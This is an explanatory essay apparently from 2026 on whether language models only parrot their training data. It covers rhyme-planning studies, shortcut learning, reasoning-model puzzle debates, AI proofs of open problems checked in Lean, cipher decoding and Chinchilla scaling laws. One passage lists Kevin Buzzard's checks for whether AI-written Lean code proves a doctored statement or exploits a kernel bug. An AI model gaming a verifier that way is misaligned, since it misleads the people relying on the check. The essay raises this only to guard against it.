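In 2026 three teams looked for the same planning in models whose weights are public. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 such models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference between a model's activations on lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it to the activations at a single token near the end of a couplet's first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. After a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues concluded that planning of this kind is universal, even in the smallest models they tested.

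*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning. Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study. The paper requires that a model's representation of a later word cause it both to produce that word and to write a context in which the word fits. The simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models tested, which had up to 14 billion parameters, the largest got over 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, so the largest model was preparing for a word it had not yet written.

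The results for couplets were less impressive. The models often carried a rhyme forward from the first line, but the words leading up to it did not make it fit any better. They mostly started the second line with little preparation and used the first line to find the rhyming sound only near the end. This is much closer to the improvisation that Anthropic's team had expected of Haiku.

A third experiment helps explain why the findings differ. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes to find information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested. They then replaced the activations there with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, because these models kept relying on the last word of the first line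 instead of the rhyme information at the line break.

Much of what the broadest survey counts as planning may therefore be a model keeping track of the sound it has to match. The Llama result also shows that probes alone are not enough, since a probe would have indicated a plan at the line break. Still, Hanna and Ameisen, as well as Ma and Rui, found stronger signs of planning in larger models, and all the models they studied were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The Haiku result still holds as something that some models sometimes do.

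### Good predictions from a bad map

A network learns a shortcut when it relies on something that usually accompanies the right answer in its training data but doesn't make the answer right. The hint words that helped BERT on its test of reasoning were a shortcut. A shortcut and a sound method can get the same score on ordinary cases, so researchers have to look for unusual cases to tell them apart.

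For their 2024 paper *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks learned to give a legal next turn almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions, it contained streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. The networks also struggled with detours. Vafa reported that closing just 1% of the streets cut one network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

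In 2025 another team led by Vafa trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, but its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity. The formula that best described them even varied from one sample of solar systems to another. The network learned only what its task required, and predicting an orbit doesn't require any knowledge of forces, so this failure is less damning than it may seem. Kepler, for example, described the planets' paths decades before Newton explained them.

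Vafa's 2024 study also included Othello, and the network trained on random games passed its tests, while the one trained on championship games did not. Li and colleagues had found a similar difference with their probes, which got at least 9.4% of squares wrong for championship games, compared with 1.7% for random ones. Champions play a narrow range of positions, and there were far fewer of their games. Random play produces many unusual positions, where only the real rules work. A network seems to acquire a coherent model when it can't predict its training data well without one. All these networks were built for the experiments, so the results don't become out of date when a new chatbot appears, but we also can't infer from them how a chatbot would do.

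McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) provide the most systematic evidence of this kind for commercial models in *Embers of Autoregression* ("autoregression" here means next-word prediction). They reasoned that a system trained to produce likely text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One such task is decoding a simple cipher in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely.

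Models also did better on familiar tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. GPT-4 could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31. It perfectly decoded a sentence from a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. With the shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

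Reasoning models reduced these effects but did not remove them. A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model did far better on rare tasks, scoring 99.9% when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word and 100% when using the first. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more tokens on the unlikely ones. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o, which lacks this kind of training, had constant accuracy from letter to letter only for English text shifted by three letters, the classic Caesar cipher. This suggests that it had memorised that cipher.

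These models are all old now, so their scores shouldn't be taken to describe the models of late 2026. As a remedy, McCoy and colleagues suggested giving models parts that involve no judgements of probability, such as the ability to run Python code, which agents now have. A program that shifts letters works equally well on sense and nonsense, so the effect should largely disappear when an agent writes one. It may well persist in answers that a model gives immediately, since pretraining still favours likely text.

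### Did reasoning models collapse?

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and their co-authors at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that reasoning models do not reason. They tested models on puzzles that could be made harder step by step. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain number of disks their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

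Critics soon objected to the design. Solving the puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15, and the models had to write out every move. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish 10 disks without a mistake only about 36% of the time, and would almost never finish 15. Alex Lawsen pointed out in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the longest solutions didn't fit in the space allowed, and that models could write a short program that produced them. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the Apple study also had no solution, but models still scored zero for not solving them.

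Lawsen's objections didn't settle everything. When *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a later study by researchers in Spain, limited the river-crossing puzzles to solvable ones, models managed very large ones easily. But they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. Eight disks take 255 moves, which should fit comfortably in a model's output. In July 2025, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* found a similar pattern with freshly generated tasks that people would find easy but tedious. The leading models of the time, including o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed every task once it was long or complex enough.

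The models of 2025 did have trouble following a simple procedure for long enough, but this does not show that their reasoning was an illusion. People also make mistakes when they copy out a thousand moves by hand, and most would rather write a program. The thresholds are also out of date, because current agents complete much longer tasks. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. That would be surprising if the model only seemed to reason. The essay still calls the science of AI reasoning far from settled.

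### Testing how a model reaches its answer

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote the parrots paper) argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. In the August 2026 Quanta Magazine podcast *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" with mechanisms unlike ours. Mitchell wants to adapt the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, who can't explain their own thinking, for use on AI.

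One of Mitchell's cautionary tales is about Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to do mathematics in the early 1900s. He answered sums by tapping a hoof, and was usually right. But when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, Hans failed. He had been watching for small, involuntary movements that questioners made when he reached the right number. More sums from people who knew the answers would only have made Hans look better at arithmetic. Pfungst found the trick by removing what it depended on, as Vafa did by closing streets and McCoy did by choosing unlikely sentences.

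People can accept a checked proof, or a program that passes thorough tests, without looking inside the model that wrote it. The model's method matters when a user can't check the answer, or when conditions differ from those of the test. The Manhattan networks, for example, gave excellent directions until a street was closed.

A model that uses a shortcut may also have a more general method. Haiku had both a shortcut to Austin and a route through Texas, and it used its memorised table of digits in an addition method that it could apply to the dates of journals. So language models do have world models, but these are partial and uneven, more coherent where training required it, and mixed with memorised answers. A model that succeeds at one task therefore may not have a general grasp of the subject. We can usually expect a person who converts Celsius to Fahrenheit to manage the same sum with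 different numbers. That expectation failed with GPT-4, so it needs to be tested for a new model.

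## Can language models find results that nobody had written down?

Open problems in mathematics, which are questions that nobody has yet answered, are an unusually clean test of the claim that language models only repeat their training data. The answers to an exam may have been in a model's training text, but the solution to an open problem can't have been, unless an old paper contained one that everybody overlooked. That is hard to believe of a famous problem that specialists have studied for decades.

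Mathematics also avoids a problem in Bender and Koller's octopus story, where the castaway supplied the meaning that a fluent reply lacked. A proof-checking program accepts or rejects a proof without reading meaning into it.

### How a proof checker works

When AI companies and mathematicians check proofs by computer, they mostly use Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely. For example, Lean defines a number as even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even starts with a + a and b + b, and uses a + b as the k for their sum. It must then show that (a + a) + (b + b) equals (a + b) + (a + b), using rules of addition from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier theorems. If a step is missing, the kernel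 rejects the proof, no matter who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds.

People used proof checkers long before language models could write proofs. A guide to Lean's reliability by the mathematician Thomas Hales lists the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that have been formalised (Hales (2026), *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

A check in Lean can still mislead. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London sets out four questions to ask about code that an AI wrote: whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not a doctored version, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean had such a bug as recently as the summer of 2026. Even when all four answers are satisfactory,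 the check covers only the Lean code. A written proof published alongside it may follow a different argument and contain its own mistakes.

### What the models proved

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time. At a singularity, some quantity grows without limit. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. OpenAI told reporters the effort took roughly 10,000 agents and cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Hales includes the result among those checked formally. The announcement also started a dispute over how much of the credit belonged to people, which the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede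 (2026) recount in *After Math*.

Four weeks later, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow thought the release contained more progress in theoretical computer science than the previous three decades, but he also pointed out that the model had failed on over 90% of the problems (Fortnow (2026), *Open No More*).

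About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the others because of a sign error. The low number of withdrawals is weak evidence that the rest are correct, since hardly anybody had read them. Buzzard also noted, in a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, that for around 38 of 290 theorems, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one manuscript contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the accompanying code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

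One of the theorems Lean did check is the Erdős–Turán conjecture. It says that if you add up 1 divided by each number in a set of positive whole numbers, and the total grows without limit, then the set contains evenly spaced runs of every length. For example, 5, 11, 17, 23 is a run of four. People had proved the conjecture for runs of three in 2020. William Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, had expected that people might prove it for runs of four, but that anything longer was out of reach.

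Another October result concerned the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. The standard fast method takes about n log n steps for n measurements. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, described the release that contained a method that takes very slightly fewer steps. In late November OpenAI settled the question for the standard type of circuit with a proof, checked in Lean, that the minimum is about n√(log n) operations, as Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*. For a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. These formulas leave out constant factors, which can be enormous, so the results are not a reason to expect faster phones.

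Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The question, open since the 1970s, concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into one number. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each has over two quintillion terms, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that makes the determinant easy to compute. Computer scientists suspected that the permanent has no such shortcut, and the two companies' models proved it. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent with only addition and multiplication takes at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) steps. A polynomial such as n⁵ equals 2^(5 log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of steps is enough.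 Both proofs came with Lean versions.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. If each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, we would expect about 30 primes up to 100, and there are 25. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate up to any n stays within roughly the square root of n, which is about what chance alone would produce. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explains it this way in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The title was sarcastic, but many readers missed this and scolded Aaronson for belittling the models.

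Claude had a great deal of help from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, who worked with it on the Riemann hypothesis for months. By his account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On 20 November he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. The written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

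Volunteers checked the proof within a day. They put Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo and found that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

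Also on 20 November, a Stanford mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A colleague had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that within about eight hours of the draft going online, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

### Colouring the plane

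One of the October results is simple enough to show what a model took from earlier work and what it added. Suppose you want to colour every point of an infinite flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. How many colours do you need? You need at least three, because the corners of a triangle with sides of length one must all be different colours. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven.

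In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four colours by finding an arrangement of 1,581 points that needs at least five. Others reduced it to 509 points. The obvious next step was to have computers search for a larger arrangement that needs at least six. When Gasarch heard that OpenAI's model had ruled out five colours, he assumed it had done so through such a search, but he writes in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that he was wrong (Gasarch, 2026).

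The model's argument starts by distinguishing tame colourings from wild ones, and it uses no such arrangement. In a tame colouring, which mathematicians call measurable, the points of each colour form a region with a definite area, so one can reason about areas and averages. In a wild one, the colours may be so finely scattered that none has a definite area. The mathematician Kenneth Falconer had shown decades earlier that every tame colouring needs at least five colours, but his proof did not cover wild ones.

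The new proof has two steps:

1. If any colouring with five colours exists, however wild, then there is also a "weak measurable" one, which is tame in a looser sense.
2. No weak measurable colouring with five colours exists.

Together they show that the plane needs at least six colours. Measurable colourings were a known idea, but Gasarch considers it new to use the weak kind to reach a conclusion about *all* colourings. Lean has checked the proof.

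### Letters that nobody could read

Old ciphers provide a similar test outside mathematics. AFP (2026) reported in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* that people using general-purpose models solved dozens of historical ciphers in the autumn of 2026. The engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on it since mid-September. Three years earlier, GPT-4 could not reliably shift letters by 12 places.

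The decoded letters were not in any model's training data, since nobody had been able to read them. A decipherment is fairly easy to check, because a wrong key normally produces gibberish. But the check is less strict than Lean's. Models favour likely text, so a model could invent a plausible letter from a general's correspondent. Requiring the same key to make sense of the whole letter guards against this. If a message is very short, several keys might work, and it may be impossible to tell which is right.

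One version of the parrot claim says that a language model can only output what its training data contained. That version is false, because such a system could not have produced these letters or the proofs. Sceptics also make other versions of the claim, and three objections to the mathematical evidence deserve an answer.

### Is it only search?

The models may be generating huge numbers of candidate proofs, nearly all of them worthless, and relying on a checker to reject the failures. A "stochastic parrot" might do as well with enough time and a strict checker. This explanation is partly right. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, and its model failed on nine in ten of the October problems.

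But a checker doesn't make blind search feasible. If a proof has 100 steps and there are ten reasonable moves at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This gap between checking and finding is the subject of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if the answer were yes, one could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long. Like most specialists, he believes the answer is no. So something has to steer the search towards promising moves, and that ability is a large part of what people mean by mathematical talent.

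The checker was often used too late to filter the model's attempts. In August, OpenAI's model solved ten open problems using roughly $2,000 worth of tokens, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The model wrote the Lean versions after it had found the arguments. The $2,000 excludes any problems it may have failed to solve, but it is still a small budget for a massive search. Checkers may have played a bigger role earlier, when developers trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, much as students learn by having their work marked.

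Human mathematics also involves a lot of search. Mathematicians try ideas, discard nearly all of them and send the rest to referees. They have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and nobody counts that failure against mathematics.

A better form of the objection is about selection. A company that tries thousands of problems and announces the ones it solved may have found only those that happened to be easy for machines. This criticism applies to the October release. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that it doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because for decades people had named that problem in advance, more often than any other, as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

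That example has a different weakness. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, points out that many people wrongly believe AI produced the proof alone, which he thinks current AI could not have done (Marcus (2026), *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*). He seems right about how the proof came about, so it is poor evidence of what Claude can do unaided. The October results are better evidence, because most of them needed only a prompt.

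### Is it only recombination?

The proofs draw on what people had already worked out. The proof of VP ≠ VNP ends with diagonalisation, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls "the oldest trick in the book". The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In August, an earlier version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem, and Anthropic acknowledged decades of earlier research by mathematicians.

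If these results are mere recombination, so is most of mathematics. Gasarch makes this point in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) by joking that AI is "merely combining known ideas and writing up the proofs badly", whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well.

Some of what the models produced also looked new to experts. One October manuscript proves the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for most of her career. In text messages that Aaronson published, she says the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction, and calls it "alien craziness". She had expected a proof to use a more natural code, and still thinks such a proof may exist.

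A sceptic could make a narrower claim that at least specifies what a recombiner couldn't do, which is invent the kind of technique that a really hard problem needs. Fortnow holds roughly this view of P versus NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he says that pointing language models at it is "like getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon". But he doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", so his prediction doesn't distinguish models from people. He also admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs within five years. A reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, and asked how anyone could be confident about what that research won't find.

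### Who asks the questions?

Humans posed all the famous problems that the models solved. Bernhard Riemann asked about the primes, and Leslie Valiant asked about the permanent. Posing a question that researchers study for a century may be harder than answering it.

This objection would also apply to Andrew Wiles, who is famous for proving a theorem that Fermat had stated 350 years earlier, yet nobody thinks Wiles was repeating Fermat. A long proof also requires its author to pose many smaller questions, such as whether every five-colouring of the plane could give rise to a weak measurable one. Still, the objection is partly right, because we can learn little from the results of autumn 2026 about whether a model can choose a problem that mathematicians will find worth years of their time.

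That matters because mathematicians often value a problem for what they learn while solving it. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that settling the Navier–Stokes question would not radically change how anyone models the weather. He valued the problem as a source of further advances and worried that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil it for that purpose.

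De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, and that 17 million lines of code do neither. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't support the claim that language models are parrots, because a system that states truths nobody knew is not repeating anyone, even if nobody can follow its proof.

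The lack of insight may also be temporary. By October, experts had come to understand an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Rubinstein is drafting a guide to the full proof with the help of three AI systems. On 22 November, the draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove.

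The proofs don't affect Searle's argument about understanding. They also don't show how models perform in law, history or management, where nothing like Lean exists and results on open-ended work are weaker.

The manuscripts show some sign of that difference. Lean accepted the proof of the unique games conjecture, but Moshkovitz found that the paper's citations were often irrelevant and that it was so badly written she could not read it without AI help. Another October manuscript improves a bound on the van der Waerden numbers, which also concern evenly spaced runs. Lean checked the new bound, but the paper misquotes the old bound.

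## Why was a ceiling expected, and how did the predictions fare?

Before the results of autumn 2026, many people who followed AI closely had concluded that language models were nearing a limit. They had two serious arguments. The first was that, according to the formulas that describe pretraining, each further gain takes far more computation than the last. The second was that people have written only a limited amount of text for models to learn from. Both arguments concern the inputs to pretraining, but most of the predictions that failed had extended them to AI as a whole.

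### The scaling law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers enlarge the model and train it on more text. Researchers call a formula fitted to this relationship a scaling law, although it describes an observed trend, like Moore's law for computer chips, and not a law of nature. Kaplan's team advised developers with ten times as much computation ("compute") to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers similarly enlarged their models much more than their training data. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

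Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that such models were much too large for the amount of text they had seen. They trained over 400 models, most of them far smaller than GPT-3, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, which the team estimated from its training runs:

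- E is the floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor could not be sure that "I really like" will continue with "chocolate". E is the loss that such a predictor would still have.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this penalty is, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text. B and β work in the same way as A and α.

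The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget C has to trade model size against the amount of training text. Replacing D with C/(6N) and minimizing the loss gives a best model size proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, this exponent is ½, so a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model 10 times larger and train it on 10 times as much text. The published α and β aren't quite equal, but the team's two other methods, which don't rely on the formula, gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49.

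As a test, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but learned from more than four times as much text, and it did better on a wide range of tasks. The table shows the published formula's results for Chinchilla and for two larger models with the same ratio of parameters to text.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Size penalty | Text penalty | Loss |
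|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000× | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Using 100 times the compute lowers the loss by only about 6%, from 1.94 to 1.81. Training can remove only the part of the loss above the floor, and that part halves, from 0.247 to 0.124. Halving it again takes another hundredfold increase. If Chinchilla had cost $10 million (an invented figure), a model that halved the gap would cost $1 billion at the same prices, and one that halved it again would cost $100 billion.

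Increasing only the model's size would achieve even less. With 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, the text penalty would stay at 0.163, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.85, which is worse than that of the model with ten times the parameters and training text.

The constants should be treated with some caution. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, and a β of 0.37 instead of 0.28. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding had also made the published values less accurate. The old constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20, which is about what the new constants imply.

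With the new constants, the same tenfold increase in size and text lowers the predicted loss from 1.97 to 1.89 and shrinks the gap above the floor by 56%. Returns still diminish, but the position of the floor is much less certain. The old formula's prediction for the larger model, 1.81, is slightly below the new floor. Every estimate of the floor comes from extending a curve beyond the losses that have been observed.

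### From loss to ability

The loss in the formula can't fall below E, but that doesn't prove that abilities will level off. A model whose loss reached E would use every clue in its text as well as possible, which would include doing every sum and following every argument wherever that helped to predict the next word. A system could be extraordinarily capable long before its loss got that low.

The loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which are either easy to predict or a matter of chance. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on hard reasoning, and a model raises the probability it gives the right token from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.0045, too little to show up in the table, but anyone using the model for hard problems would notice the difference at once. A model can also lower its loss by learning the phrasing of more websites, which may not be useful to anyone.

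A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in test scores. The published formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only about 0.06 more than Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, which was more than 7 points above Gopher. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) also warns that loss is an imperfect guide to performance on tasks.

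Returns in loss had also been diminishing from the start, including the years in which models went from GPT-2, which could not add three and five, to GPT-4. Diminishing returns didn't prevent those gains in ability, so they can't by themselves show that the gains are about to end.

The formula also holds only for a particular way of training, and better methods change it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's was equivalent to using 1.75 times as much compute for a model the size of GPT-2, and four times as much for one the size of Google's PaLM (540 billion parameters). Developers now often depart from Chinchilla's proportions on purpose. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed *training* budget, but a smaller model trained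 for much longer is cheaper to run. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning and inference compute.

Researchers are still revising the formula. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), a new version's predictions for larger models had about a third of the error of Chinchilla's formula. But the new version was only slightly better for the most distant predictions, which are the ones an argument about a ceiling depends on.

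The scaling law still gives sceptics good reason to expect that further gains from pretraining will keep getting more expensive. Each step needs 100 times the compute of the last, so the trend has to slow when nobody will pay for the next one. But the law doesn't predict what a model will be able to do by then.

### How much text is there?

The second argument starts from the text penalty. If size alone is not enough, developers need ever more text, but people have written a limited amount. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated when developers would have used all of it. Their current estimates start from 2024.

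They multiplied the number of web pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a page, and estimated that the searchable web held about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Because much of the web is of little use for training, they assumed that developers could use only 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates. But a model can learn from the same text more than once, and they judged that repetition could have the effect of up to five times as much text. With both adjustments, they estimated an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

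The largest training datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4 times a year. At that rate they would grow fortyfold in a little over four years, by 2028. Allowing for the uncertainties, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that models would use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained small models for unusually long. They concluded that public text written by people could not sustain scaling beyond this decade.

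Reaching this limit by training on 400 trillion tokens in Chinchilla's proportions would take roughly 85,000 times as much compute as training Chinchilla did. Under the published formula, the resulting model would have a loss of about 1.74, which would close more than 80% of the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor. The exact figures are unreliable because the extrapolation is so long, but they suggest that developers could run short of money or electricity before they run short of text.

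Villalobos and colleagues did not predict that progress would stop when the text ran out. They discuss training on text written by models, learning from other kinds of data and getting more out of each token. They estimate that the world's video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens, more than twice their estimate for text on the searchable web, though a token of video may teach a language model much less than a token of text. They cite evidence that repeating text and adding computer code can make up for losing as much as 75% of the text. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall scaling.

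The forecast period has now begun, but it is too early to say whether the forecast is right. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a commentary on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the index still gives 2026 to 2032 as a possible range for "peak data", the point when good human text is effectively exhausted. The commentary also suggests that AI may be approaching "a structural ceiling", but that doesn't follow from the forecast, which concerns only one input.

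Developers may notice the shortage well before they have used all the available text, because they use the best text first. In November 2024, people familiar with OpenAI's work told the technology publication The Information that developers had already largely got what they could out of publicly available text, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

### The wall of 2022

The best-known prediction of a plateau, Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, appeared in *Nautilus* in March 2022, before most of this evidence. (Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers, which includes all language models.) The text is more careful than the title. Marcus writes that "we may already be running into scaling limits", and "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

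Marcus argued that scaling laws are only observations, so they might stop holding, and that they measure how well a model predicts words, which is different from comprehension. Here Marcus quoted the phrase "stochastic parrots", linking doubts about whether models understand language to doubts about how far they could improve. The essay also cites research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which models larger than GPT-3 started to falter on measures of toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one of the essay's examples, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continues the story by saying that the person drinks it and is now dead.

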